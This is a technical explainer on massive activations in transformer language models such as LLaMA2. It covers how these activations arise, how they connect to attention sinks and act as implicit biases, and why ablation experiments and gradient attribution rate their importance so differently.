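# Massive activations as implicit bias terms, and why gradient attribution underrates them

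## Bias terms, ablation and gradient attribution

Massive activations are single numbers inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. They are thousands of times larger than the numbers around them and stay almost the same from one input to the next. A model typically has only a handful. They interest researchers who study the inner workings of networks because two standard ways of measuring how much an internal value matters can give very different results for them.

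In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured the activations at a single layer of Meta's LLaMA2-7B language model. Four had magnitudes of about 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median was 0.2. Over 100 texts, the largest averaged about 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. Setting the four activations to zero destroys the model's ability to predict text, but setting them to their averages has almost no effect.

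So the model depends on the constant value of these numbers. Gradient attribution, the usual low-compute test of importance, measures how much the output would change if one nudged each internal value slightly. A slight change to a number this large may barely affect the output, in which case the test would rank the four near the bottom. That low rank is a prediction from the mathematics of the network, and only measurements at these exact positions can confirm it.

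### The residual stream and its layers

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, set out what follows in the Llama family, whose design strongly influenced later open models such as Qwen and Mistral. Each layer has two blocks: an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on:

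h_next = h + F(RMSNorm(h))

Here h is the hidden state, the current vector at one position, and F is the attention or feed-forward computation. The hidden state equals the original token vector plus every update so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Since blocks only add to it, a large number added by an early block stays until a later block adds its negative. An "activation" here means one entry of the stream, at one token position, after one layer.

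The blocks work on a rescaled copy of h, and because the rescaling comes before the block, engineers call the arrangement pre-norm. In Llama the rescaling step is RMSNorm, short for root mean square normalization:

y = √d · h / ‖h‖

where d is the number of entries in h and ‖h‖ is its length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Whatever goes in, the output has length √d. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced RMSNorm as a cheaper form of LayerNorm, an older step that also subtracts the mean of the entries. Their version multiplies each entry by a learned gain as well; the formula above omits it because the next weight matrix can absorb it.

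Doubling h doesn't change y. The output vector also always has the same length, so a single huge entry in h shrinks the rest. For example, the vector (1000, 1, −1, 0.5) has a length of almost exactly 1,000, and √4 is 2, so RMSNorm divides each entry by about 500 and returns roughly (2, 0.002, −0.002, 0.001).

After the last layer, the model normalizes the hidden state once more and multiplies it by a matrix to get logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token.

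### Attention and its sinks

An attention block contains many heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the normalized vectors by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value for every token. The score between the current token and another is the dot product of the current token's query with the other token's key, divided by a constant. The softmax function then turns the scores x₁, x₂, … into weights:

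p_i = e^(x_i) / Σ_j e^(x_j)

and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values, Σ p_i v_i. In a language model each token has access only to itself and to earlier tokens. The weights are all positive and add up to one. The exponential also makes modest leads decisive: with four tokens that score 4, 0, 0 and 0, the leading token takes about 95% of the weight.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, noticed that the first few tokens of a text take a surprisingly large share of the attention weight, whatever those tokens are. They named such tokens attention sinks. They explain that the weights must add up to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no earlier token matches the current query well. Almost every later token can see the opening tokens, so training can easily make them the place where spare weight goes.

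### Biases, explicit and implicit

A linear layer with a bias computes y = Wx + b, where the weight matrix W and the bias vector b are both learned in training. The layer adds the same b whatever the input x is. The blocks of a Llama model, as Sun and colleagues write them out in their 2026 paper, have no bias terms, so each linear layer computes only Wx.

A network can get the same effect by another route. Suppose that entry j of the input always sits close to some constant c. Then

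Wx = (the contribution of all other entries) + c · w_j

where w_j is column j of W. The last term is the same vector on every input, just as b would be. This is what an implicit bias means here: a near-constant internal value that does the work of a bias parameter without being one. (The phrase has nothing to do with prejudice.)

A real bias term b acts at every token position, whereas a massive activation sits at only one or a few. The activation can therefore act as a bias for other tokens only through attention, and the tokens that carry massive activations are often attention sinks.

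### What counts as a massive activation

Sun and colleagues (2024) define massive activations in terms they call loose. An activation is massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude of its hidden state. Here, "hidden state" means the vectors at all token positions of a layer together. Because the ratio is approximate, borderline cases are unclear. In the LLaMA2-7B measurements above, the fifth-largest value is 156.9, roughly 800 times the median, yet Sun and colleagues describe at most four massive activations in this model.

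A massive activation is a single number identified by its layer, token position and feature dimension (the index of an entry in the vector). In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occur in feature dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token in the text and at the first full stop or line break. This makes four numbers, or two if the text has neither a full stop nor a line break. A massive-activation token is a position whose vector contains such values. Sun and colleagues (2026) call it a spike token.

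Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) had earlier described something that sounds much the same in *LLM.int8()*. They wanted to run language models with 8-bit numbers, but a few feature dimensions with unusually large values kept ruining the precision. They count a dimension as an outlier feature if its values reach a magnitude of at least 6.0 in at least 25% of the layers and at least 6% of the token positions. In models with 6.7 billion parameters, these outliers affect 75% of positions, which amounts to about 150,000 large values per sequence, all in six dimensions.

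In a table of the hidden state with a row for each token and a column for each feature, an outlier feature is a whole column that is moderately large in most rows, and a massive activation is one enormous cell. Sun and colleagues applied the outlier criteria and found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which was a dimension with massive activations. Results about outlier features therefore cannot be assumed to hold for massive activations.

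### Ablation and patching

Researchers test whether a component matters by changing it and measuring the effect on the output. The component may be one activation, a neuron, an attention head or the whole vector at one position. The measurement requires a single number computed from the output, called the metric. A common choice is the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer.

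Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the main interventions. Zero ablation replaces a component's activations with zeros, and mean ablation replaces them with their average over a dataset. They consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for an activation.

When a value hardly varies, zero ablation tests whether the network depends on it at all, while mean ablation tests whether the network depends on its small variations. Zero ablation moves the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B by about 2,557 units, and mean ablation typically moves it by roughly 141. If the activation acts as a bias, we would expect zero ablation to cause heavy damage and mean ablation to cause none.

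The network may never encounter a zero at that position in normal use, so some of the damage from zero ablation may come from how unusual the value is. Partly for this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda prefer activation patching, which replaces an activation with the value it takes on another input. In their example, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites a chosen activation with the saved one, and checks how the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" change. Repeating this for every component shows where the model handles the landmark.

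Such a map covers only what differs between the two prompts. Both are in English and state a fact, so a component that handles either of those features has much the same value in both runs, and swapping it changes little. Likewise, when a massive activation sits at the same token in both prompts, its value is nearly the same, so even exact patching finds almost no effect. This correctly shows that the activation does little to distinguish the Louvre from the Colosseum, but not whether the network would work without it. Testing that requires a baseline far from the activation's usual value, such as zero.

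### The first-order estimate and its cost

Each of these interventions takes a forward pass, one complete run of the network from input to output, and testing N components requires N separate interventions on each prompt (*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, 2026). Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron nodes for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model. At one forward pass a second, testing them all on one pair of prompts would take about 85 years, and a stable result needs an average over many pairs.

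Calculus offers a shortcut. A backward pass works through the network from output to input and yields the gradient, which is the slope of the metric with respect to every activation at once. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed using these slopes to estimate what patching would have found. Write a for the current value of a component, a′ for the new value and M for the metric as a function of that component. The exact effect of the patch, in the form that Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, give it, is

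Δ = M(a′) − M(a)

and the attribution patching estimate is

Δ̂ = (a′ − a) · ∇ₐM

or, in words, (new value − old value) · gradient, with the gradient taken at the old value. This is a first-order Taylor expansion. It treats the metric as a straight line all the way from a to a′. If the component is a vector, one multiplies entry by entry and adds up the products.

Setting a′ to zero turns the formula into −a · ∇ₐM, the first-order estimate of the effect of zero ablation. Apart from the minus sign, this is the score called gradient × activation, and computing it requires no second prompt. The estimate for mean ablation replaces a′ with the average activation. For a near-constant activation, this estimate is small simply because the activation is already close to its average.

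Gradient × activation can be large for a massive activation, because the score multiplies the gradient by the activation's size. An ordinary activation of 5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 1, and an activation of 2,557 reaches about the same score with a gradient of only 0.0004. A massive activation therefore scores low only if its gradient is small enough to offset its size.

All these estimates take little compute. As *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) explains, one ordinary backward pass gives every gradient they require. Two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass are therefore enough to score every component in the network. Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the whole procedure is equivalent to about four forward passes. OpenAI's GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, and patching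 each one separately at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, or about 30,000 times as much compute.

He argues that it can be trusted because a patch is normally a small, local change, which a straight line approximates well. Setting an activation of 2,557 to zero is a large change, and the gradient at the original value may not predict the output at zero well.

Zhang and Wang describe attribution patching as a standard tool in the automated search for circuits, the groups of components that together produce a behaviour. Careful users treat the scores as provisional. Kramár and colleagues rank all components by estimated effect, then run exact patching from the top of the list down. This check removes false positives, which are components that score high but don't matter. It misses false negatives, which have a large true effect but a score near zero, because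 they rank too low to be checked. Nanda considers false negatives much worse than false positives in a method meant for exploration.

The evidence on how often such errors occur comes mostly from swapping activations between prompts. Kramár and colleagues restrict their definition to values that an activation takes on some input, which excludes zero ablation and mean ablation. Applying their findings to the removal of a massive activation requires a further argument about how the network behaves as that activation moves from its usual value to zero.

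## Observations of trained language models: size, position, constancy and the path into attention

Massive activations are easy to find in any model with public weights by running text through it, saving the hidden state after each layer and sorting the values by size. Sun and colleagues (2024) examined 25 language models from eight families this way, and took their main measurements over 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens from RedPajama, an open training dataset. The largest values they report, in LLaMA2-70B, exceed 15,000.

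### Where massive activations sit

Within one model, massive activations occur in the same few feature dimensions regardless of the text. Their token positions are less fixed and follow a pattern that differs from model to model.

| Model | Feature dimensions | Tokens | Largest magnitude | Median magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 1415, 2533 | first token; first full stop or line break | 2,622 | 0.2 |
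| LLaMA2-13B | 2100, 4743 | first token | 1,264 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2070, 3398 | first token; delimiters; some words such as "and" and "of" | 7,100 | 0.3 |

In every language model that Sun and colleagues classify, massive activations appear at the first token. In LLaMA2-13B, GPT-2 and MPT, they appear only there. In Mixtral, Mistral-7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 and LLaMA2-70B, they also appear at commas and other delimiters and at words that mean little by themselves. In LLaMA2-70B, the token "2" can have them when it is part of a date or a year, but not every number has them. Further training for chat leaves their values and positions largely unchanged, although Mixtral's chat version no longer has them at line breaks.

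Sun and colleagues conjecture that massive activations appear at the first token because a constant stored there is available to every later token, and at full stops and words like "of" because these carry little meaning, so a model loses little by overwriting them. They also suggest that the activations may appear only after a few layers because the model needs those layers to pass on whatever meaning the token has.

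### How much they vary

To measure constancy, Sun and colleagues recorded the two largest activations in each of the 100 sequences. For comparison, they also recorded the activations at three ordinary positions, whose average magnitudes lie at the top 1%, the top 10% and the median of the hidden state. The table gives the means and standard deviations.

| Position | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B |
|---|---|---|
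| Largest | 2556.8 ± 141.0 | −1277.5 ± 14.6 |
| Second largest | −1507.0 ± 83.0 | −787.8 ± 8.0 |
| Top 1% | −0.14 ± 0.6 | 0.9 ± 0.7 |
| Top 10% | 0.0 ± 0.5 | −0.3 ± 0.8 |
| Median | 0.2 ± 0.3 | −0.3 ± 0.6 |

The standard deviation of the largest activation is about 5.5% of its mean in LLaMA2-7B and 1.1% in LLaMA2-13B. At five of the six ordinary positions, the standard deviation is larger than the mean, and at the sixth it is nearly as large (0.9 ± 0.7).

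Massive activations vary little relative to their size, but in absolute terms the largest one in LLaMA2-7B varies several hundred times more than an ordinary activation. Relative variation is the more useful measure here because RMSNorm removes the hidden state's overall scale before any block processes it.

The two largest activations in LLaMA2-7B have opposite signs but vary by the same proportion, 5.5%. That would happen if a single cause scaled both.

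### How an early block creates them

Sun and colleagues (2026) found such a cause when they followed the residual stream through Llama and Qwen models one block at a time. Each layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, so they number the blocks in LLaMA2-7B's 32 layers from 1 to 64. In that model, block 4, the feed-forward block of layer 2, adds the massive activations to the stream in one step. Over the next 57 blocks, the additions to those dimensions are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations, so their values barely change. Block 62 then adds values of about the same size with the opposite sign, which returns the hidden state to its ordinary range.

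They call these step-up and step-down blocks. In Qwen3-8B, which has 72 blocks, block 14 is the step-up block and blocks 70 and 72 are the step-down blocks. This agrees with the earlier measurements on LLaMA2-7B, where massive activations first appear in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

The ordinary entries at the same token remain alongside the massive ones and regain their relative size once the step-down block has cancelled the large values. They are still useful because the model has to predict the second token from the hidden state at the first.

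The step-up happens inside the feed-forward block. Its input is the normalized vector y. The block multiplies y by two weight matrices, W_gate and W_up, and applies a function called SiLU to the first product. It then multiplies the two results entry by entry (written ⊙) and applies a third matrix:

F(y) = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate y) ⊙ (W_up y))

SiLU(x) equals x / (1 + e^(−x)), which is close to x when x is large and positive. At the tokens that end up with massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues found that SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged in both direction and length. If one leaves it out, each entry of the output is a sum of products of two linear functions of y, which makes it a quadratic function:

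F(y)_k ≈ yᵀ S_k y

Here k is the feature dimension and S_k is a symmetric matrix that combines the block's weights. In the few dimensions that carry massive activations, S_k is far larger than elsewhere, and a single eigenvalue λ_k dwarfs all the others. (An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, and the eigenvalue is the amount of stretch.) With s for the matching eigenvector, scaled to length one, the output simplifies to

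F(y)_k ≈ λ_k (s · y)²

The block's output thus depends on the square of y's component along one direction, s. Because RMSNorm gives y a length of √d, this squared term equals d · cos²θ, where θ is the angle between y and s. In LLaMA2-7B, d is 4,096. The squared term averages about 1 for a vector in a random direction and reaches 4,096 for one that points exactly along s, so alignment alone can make the output thousands of times larger.

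The direction s is nearly the same for all the dimensions with massive activations. A token that lines up with it therefore receives massive values in all of them, in ratios that depend only on the eigenvalues λ_k. If one opening word lines up slightly less well than another, all its massive activations are smaller by the same proportion. This fits the matching 5.5% difference in LLaMA2-7B, and the signs of the eigenvalues would explain the opposite signs. Sun and colleagues studied this mechanism most closely in LLaMA2-7B, and they report that other models share it but differ in the details.

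Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, independently found that massive activations originate in a single layer in each of ten models. This is layer 7 in Qwen3-8B and layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B, which matches the earliest step-up blocks in those models. They put more emphasis on the normalization just before the feed-forward block. At that layer, the first token's vector is concentrated in the dimensions where RMSNorm has its largest learned gains, so it enters the feed-forward block already amplified. When they removed this normalization step, the massive activation persisted but was much smaller. When they removed the feed-forward block instead, large values still appeared in the middle layers but faded with depth.

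The two accounts are compatible because Sun and colleagues fold the gains into the weight matrix that follows them. A small discrepancy remains in Qwen3-4B, where Shi and colleagues saw massive activations reappear at the first token in the last two layers, which they leave unexplained.

### Why the first token

Even if the trigger is a direction, almost any token can set it off at the start of a sequence. Sun and colleagues tested each token in the vocabulary in that position. In LLaMA2-7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens (99.65%) produced massive activations, and across seven models the share ranged from 98.40% to 99.93%. Most of the tokens that didn't are rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose vectors have hardly moved from their random starting values. Tokens that produce massive activations at the start rarely do so later in the sequence.

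So position matters far more than meaning, and the reason lies in how attention works at the first token. That token has access only to itself. The softmax of a single score is 1 whatever the score is, so the query and the key make no difference, and every head outputs the token's own value vector. The whole attention block then reduces to

attention output at the first token = W_VO · y

where W_VO is the sum, over all heads, of the output matrix times the value matrix. These are learned weights, so W_VO is the same on every prompt. At a later token the output is a weighted average over many value vectors and changes with the context. At the first token it is always the same linear map of y, and training can shape that map so that it turns almost any opening token towards s.

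Nothing else in the prompt can therefore affect the first token's hidden state at any layer. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) note in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that this hidden state is just the original token vector after a series of fixed transformations. In LLaMA2-13B only the first token carries massive activations, so the standard deviation of 14.6 measures how much these activations vary from one opening token to another.

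Many systems also put the same special beginning-of-sequence token in front of every text, which makes the first token's massive activations identical on every prompt. Sun and colleagues (2024) left this token out of their main experiments, so their figures reflect real variation. Shi and colleagues point out that Qwen3-4B doesn't use one, so the constancy they observe there can't come from a fixed opening token.

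Unlike the first token, full stops and line breaks have earlier tokens to attend to. According to Sun and colleagues (2026), the vectors of these delimiters point almost the same way as the learned gains of RMSNorm, which makes them unusually large after normalization. In the early layers, many heads then put most of their weight on the delimiter itself, regardless of what came before. This leaves the delimiter nearly as isolated as a first token, and the same linear maps push it towards the same direction.

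An experiment by Gu and colleagues also supports this explanation. They count a head as having an attention sink if the first token receives more than 30% of the attention on average. In LLaMA2-7B, 92.47% of heads meet this criterion on natural text and 90.13% on random tokens. When they fed the model a single repeated token, the figure dropped to zero.

The account above predicts this. If all tokens are the same, they have the same value vector, and any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector, so every position receives what the first token receives. Gu and colleagues prove that the hidden states are then equal at all positions in models that encode position as Llama does. All the tokens carry massive activations, and the attention spreads out over them. In GPT2-XL, which adds a separate position vector to each token, the repeated tokens are not identical, and 62.28% of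 heads still have a sink.

### From a huge number to a near-constant input

LLaMA2-7B has four massive activations, with magnitudes 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. The ratio between their two dimensions is fixed across tokens, and 2,622/1,547 and 802/477 are both about 1.7, which implies that the larger two belong to one token and the smaller two to another. Later blocks do not receive these values directly, because RMSNorm rescales them first.

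The first pair gives its token's vector a length of about 3,044. RMSNorm multiplies this vector by √4096 = 64 and divides it by its length. The two large entries become about 55.1 and 32.5, and an ordinary entry of 0.2 becomes 0.004. The other token's vector has a length of about 933, and the same calculation gives 55.0, 32.7 and 0.014. The first token's massive activations are about three times as large as the other's, but the next block receives almost the same vector from both.

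Sun and colleagues describe the normalized vector as sparse, because nearly all its entries are close to zero, and as near-constant. Before the step-up block in LLaMA2-7B, the tokens that will carry massive activations have clearly different hidden states. After it, the cosine similarity between these states approaches 1.0, so they point in almost the same direction. The differences in meaning between a word and a full stop are still in the residual stream, but normalization shrinks them to almost nothing. LayerNorm has the same effect. In Phi-2, which uses it, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that the normalized vectors of a word and a line break became extremely similar.

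Since RMSNorm discards a vector's length, what later blocks receive depends on its direction, which a table of means and standard deviations for single entries doesn't measure. Shi and colleagues measured direction in Qwen3-4B. They gave the model common-sense, mathematics and logic questions, as well as open-ended text, with inputs ranging from about 10 tokens to more than 1,000. The massive activation appeared at layer 7 every time. From there through the middle layers, the length of the first token's hidden state stayed stable, and so did its cosine similarity to the hidden states from other inputs. In this model, both size and direction are therefore nearly constant across texts and across these layers.

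### What attention adds at later tokens

An attention head multiplies the normalized vector by its key matrix. With only two entries of any size, a and b, almost all of the key comes from two columns of that matrix:

k ≈ y_a · (column a of W_K) + y_b · (column b of W_K)

The same holds for the value vector, with W_V in place of W_K, so a token with massive activations has nearly the same key and value on every input. This key and value therefore act almost purely as the implicit bias described earlier.

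A constant key gives an attention head a fixed target. Sun and colleagues averaged the pre-softmax attention scores over all heads in each layer of LLaMA2-7B. From layer 3 on, just after the massive activations appear, scores between ordinary tokens are mostly negative, while scores for the massive-activation tokens are slightly positive. The softmax magnifies this gap, so a token whose score is 6 higher than another's gets about 400 times the weight. The delimiter receives this weight as well as the first token, which ties the sink more closely to the massive activations than to the opening position.

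In LLaMA3-8B, the first token's score is high because queries from later tokens point in nearly the same direction as its key. A score is the length of the query times the length of the key times the cosine of the angle between them, so a short key can still get a high score if the angle is small. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's keys are much shorter than those of other tokens, even though its hidden state is much longer. Sun and colleagues (2026) add that the alignment varies by head. Sinks appear in heads whose queries lie closer to the constant key than to ordinary keys, while attention in the other heads follows the content of the text.

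To find out what a sink contributes, Sun and colleagues (2024) split the attention output at each token k into two parts. Write C for the set of massive-activation tokens, p_i for the weight that token k places on token i, and v_i for the value vector of token i:

output at k = Σ_{i in C} p_i v_i + Σ_{i not in C} p_i v_i

They plotted both parts for the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." in LLaMA2-7B, where C contains "Summer" and the first full stop. The contribution from C was nearly identical at every token. They repeated this with four other prompts at layers 3, 15 and 30, and within each layer the contribution looked much the same across prompts.

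The evidence for this constancy is a set of plots from one model. It fits the mechanism, which already implies that each v_i is almost constant. But the sum over C stays constant only if the sum of the weights p_i on those tokens also stays about the same, as it does when a head places nearly all its attention on them.

### A bias or a way to do nothing

Researchers disagree about what this constant contribution is for. Sun and colleagues regard it as a bias, a fixed vector added to the attention output in an architecture that has no parameter for it. Others think the sink matters because it lets a head put its spare attention on a token with a very small value vector, and so add almost nothing to the output. Researchers call this a no-op, after the programming term for an instruction that has no effect.

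Measurements of value vectors favour the no-op explanation. Gu and colleagues found that the first token in LLaMA3-8B has short keys and much shorter value vectors than the average of the other tokens. They conclude that a sink acts as a bias on the keys alone, which stores surplus attention and need not contribute to the output.

The model learned gains and a value matrix that together map the direction of the first token's input to a short value vector. The input's size can't explain this, because RMSNorm gives every token's vector the same length before the gains apply.

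Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, report the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B and call it a value-state drain. They measure each token's value vector after the head's output matrix, so their figure is the amount the head would add to the residual stream if that token received all of the head's attention. They also show that one head in LLaMA2-7B (head 25 of layer 16, counting from zero) is active on computer code from GitHub but dormant on Wikipedia text, where its attention goes to the sink.

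They reproduced this in a very small model, where the head's task is known. In their artificial data, the next character usually depends only on the current one, but after any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), it is a copy of the character before the trigger. A transformer with one layer and one head learned to handle the ordinary characters in its feed-forward block and the copying in its attention head. At a trigger, the head attended to the preceding character. At all other characters, where no copying was needed, it attended to the beginning-of-sequence token, which had the smallest value vector in the prompt, so the head added very little. It is uncertain how far this result applies to a model with a thousand heads, though the code-and-Wikipedia head behaves in the same way.

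Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, suggest why a deep model would need an attention sink. Many layers of attention could mix information between tokens so much that the tokens become hard to tell apart, which they call over-mixing. Attention that goes to the first token doesn't mix the others. In support, they show that sink strength depends on the model's depth and context length, both of which affect the amount of mixing.

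The bias and no-op readings are more compatible than they seem. Suppose a sink receives 95% of a head's attention and has a value vector one tenth as long as an ordinary one. It contributes 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 of an ordinary value vector. The remaining tokens share 5% of the attention and contribute at most 0.05. The sink's constant contribution is then most of what the head adds, as the decomposition suggests, but the head adds only about a tenth of what an active head would. LLaMA2-7B has 32 heads in each layer, so their small constants could still matter when added together.

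We can't tell how large that sum is from the published measurements, because they come from different models. The plots of the constant contribution come from LLaMA2-7B, while the main evidence for short value vectors comes from LLaMA3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. A direct test would be to add up the constant contribution over all heads in one model and compare its length with that of the rest of the attention block's output.

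The word "bias" does not quite fit the head that switches between code and Wikipedia. A true bias adds the same vector on every input. In this head the sink's value vector may be constant, but the weight on it changes with the text, so the head adds a fixed vector at varying strength. Sun and colleagues (2026) allow for this by treating the massive activations as constants that work like model parameters, and the sinks as gates that turn individual heads up or down depending on the input.

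Shi and colleagues argue that sinks carry useful signals, because performance fell when they removed the sinks completely and improved when they only weakened them. The fall is weak evidence, since removing an outlet for spare attention would do harm even if the outlet carried no signal. The review in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) concluded that research on sinks lacked definitive answers. The disagreement has continued since. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that handle both images and text, cites work on each side, including a recent claim that the sink encodes global information about the input.

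For attribution, the two readings differ in why removing a massive activation would do damage. If the constant is a bias, later blocks lose a vector they rely on. If it is a no-op, removing it changes the key and the sink disappears. The attention it absorbed then moves to ordinary tokens with full-sized values, and heads that should have added nothing add unwanted content. In both cases, removal can have a large effect even though the activation carries almost no information about the text.

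### Constancy and importance

Massive activations may have a large effect, but these observations don't establish that, because a value can also be constant when nothing depends on it. If training left some dimension at 500 and no later computation used it, its mean and standard deviation would look just as striking. The attention patterns make this unlikely for massive activations, since so much of the attention goes to the tokens that carry them. But a model might predict text equally well if its spare attention went elsewhere.

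To find out whether a model's predictions depend on a massive activation, one has to change its value and keep the text the same. Comparing predictions across different texts isn't enough. In LLaMA2-7B, 113 vocabulary items fail to produce massive activations at the first position, but most of them are rare characters that hardly appeared in training, so the model would probably predict badly after them anyway.

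## Ablation experiments in language models

Sun and colleagues (2024) ran this test on LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B. Once per run, they overwrote the massive activations in the output of the layer where those activations first appear (layer 2 in the smaller model, layer 4 in the larger), then let the computation continue as normal. Later blocks normally add very little to the same dimensions, so the massive values should not return.

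### Zero and mean ablation in LLaMA2

Sun and colleagues replaced the activation with either zero or its average over 100 sequences from RedPajama. They then measured the models' perplexity on text from WikiText (Wikipedia articles), C4 (web pages) and PG-19 (books). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. A perplexity of 5 corresponds, on average, to the uncertainty of an even choice among five tokens. The researchers also averaged the models' accuracy on five question sets, BoolQ, PIQA, WinoGrande, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, with no worked examples in the prompt.

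| Model | Massive activations | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
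| LLaMA2-13B | set to mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

Three of the question sets offer two options and the other two usually offer four, so random guessing would score about 40%. Both models score slightly below that when their massive activations are set to zero. The infinite perplexities probably come from the limits of computer arithmetic, because a softmax gives every token a probability above zero. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Roy Chowdhury et al., 2025) repeats the zero ablation on LLaMA2-7B and reports a WikiText perplexity of 8,115.

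Zeroing the massive activations makes the model collapse, but replacing them with their mean is harmless. Together, these results show that the model depends on the value of these activations but not on how it varies between texts, as it would with a bias parameter. Both results are needed for this conclusion. If the activations carried vital information about the text, zeroing them would also cause a collapse, but replacing them with the mean would do damage too, because the mean is the same for every text. If no later layer used them, replacing them with the mean would be harmless, but so would zeroing them.

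As a control, Sun and colleagues zeroed the same number of activations with magnitudes close to the median, and performance did not drop, so zeroing a few activations is not harmful in itself. But this control changes each activation by only about 0.2, far less than zeroing a massive activation does. Mean ablation partly addresses this limitation because it typically changes the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B by 141, hundreds of times the median, without harming performance.

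RMSNorm can explain why a shift of 141 has so little effect, since it removes the common scale of the two massive values at a token. By the same reasoning, reducing the first token's massive activations to the size of those at the full stop, which are a third as large, would probably have little effect. Damage would begin only when they came much closer to the size of ordinary activations.

### Models in which removal does little harm

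Owen and colleagues applied both interventions to 18 models and found massive activations in all except OLMo-2-1124-7B. They computed the averages from the massive activations in 100 RedPajama samples, using one mean for the starting position and another for all later positions. They ran each model with and without the beginning-of-sequence token, because most models expect it but Sun and colleagues had left it out of their main experiments. The table gives WikiText perplexities with the token included.

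| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 2.62 × 10⁷ |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| OLMo-7B-0724 | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172.25 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
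| Gemma-3-1B | 9.79 | 10.21 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| Phi-2 | 64.40 | 64.30 |

Setting the activations to their means changed WikiText perplexity by at most 0.02 in all 17 models, so the activations are nearly constant in every model. The models differ in how much they depend on that constant. Without it, six collapse, three are badly damaged, and eight continue to work.

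Some of those eight models do get worse. Gemma-2-9B's perplexity rises by 0.71, more than the 0.59 gap between LLaMA2-7B and the much larger LLaMA2-13B in Sun and colleagues' test. Falcon-2-11B's perplexity rises from 9.87 to 11.86 on the books in PG-19. The clearest exceptions are OPT-6.7B, whose perplexity changes by at most 0.01 on any of the three datasets, and GPT-2, whose perplexity changes by at most 0.15. Phi-2 doesn't get worse either, but it predicts the text poorly to begin with.

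Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to tell the harmful cases from the harmless ones, but they did notice a weak pattern. Removal tends to do more damage in models where the massive activations appear within a few layers, stay flat and then vanish quickly, as in LLaMA2-7B. By contrast, they grow in several steps across the middle layers in Falcon-2-11B, and build up gradually in OPT and Phi-2. Gemma-7B doesn't fit the pattern, because its largest values spike at the last layer, yet it suffers the worst collapse.

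This pattern suggests that the single edit may not have removed the massive activations from every model. If later layers also add to the same dimensions, zeroing the values where they first appear leaves those additions in place. The small effect in Falcon-2-11B could then mean that the activations reappeared in later layers. Checking those layers after the edit would show whether they did.

Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B have massive activations only when the beginning-of-sequence token is present, and all three predict text badly without it. In Gemma-2-9B, leaving out the token raises perplexity from 6.38 to 122.60, whereas keeping it and zeroing its massive activations raises perplexity only to 7.09. Either the token also matters to this model for another reason, or the zeroing was incomplete here too.

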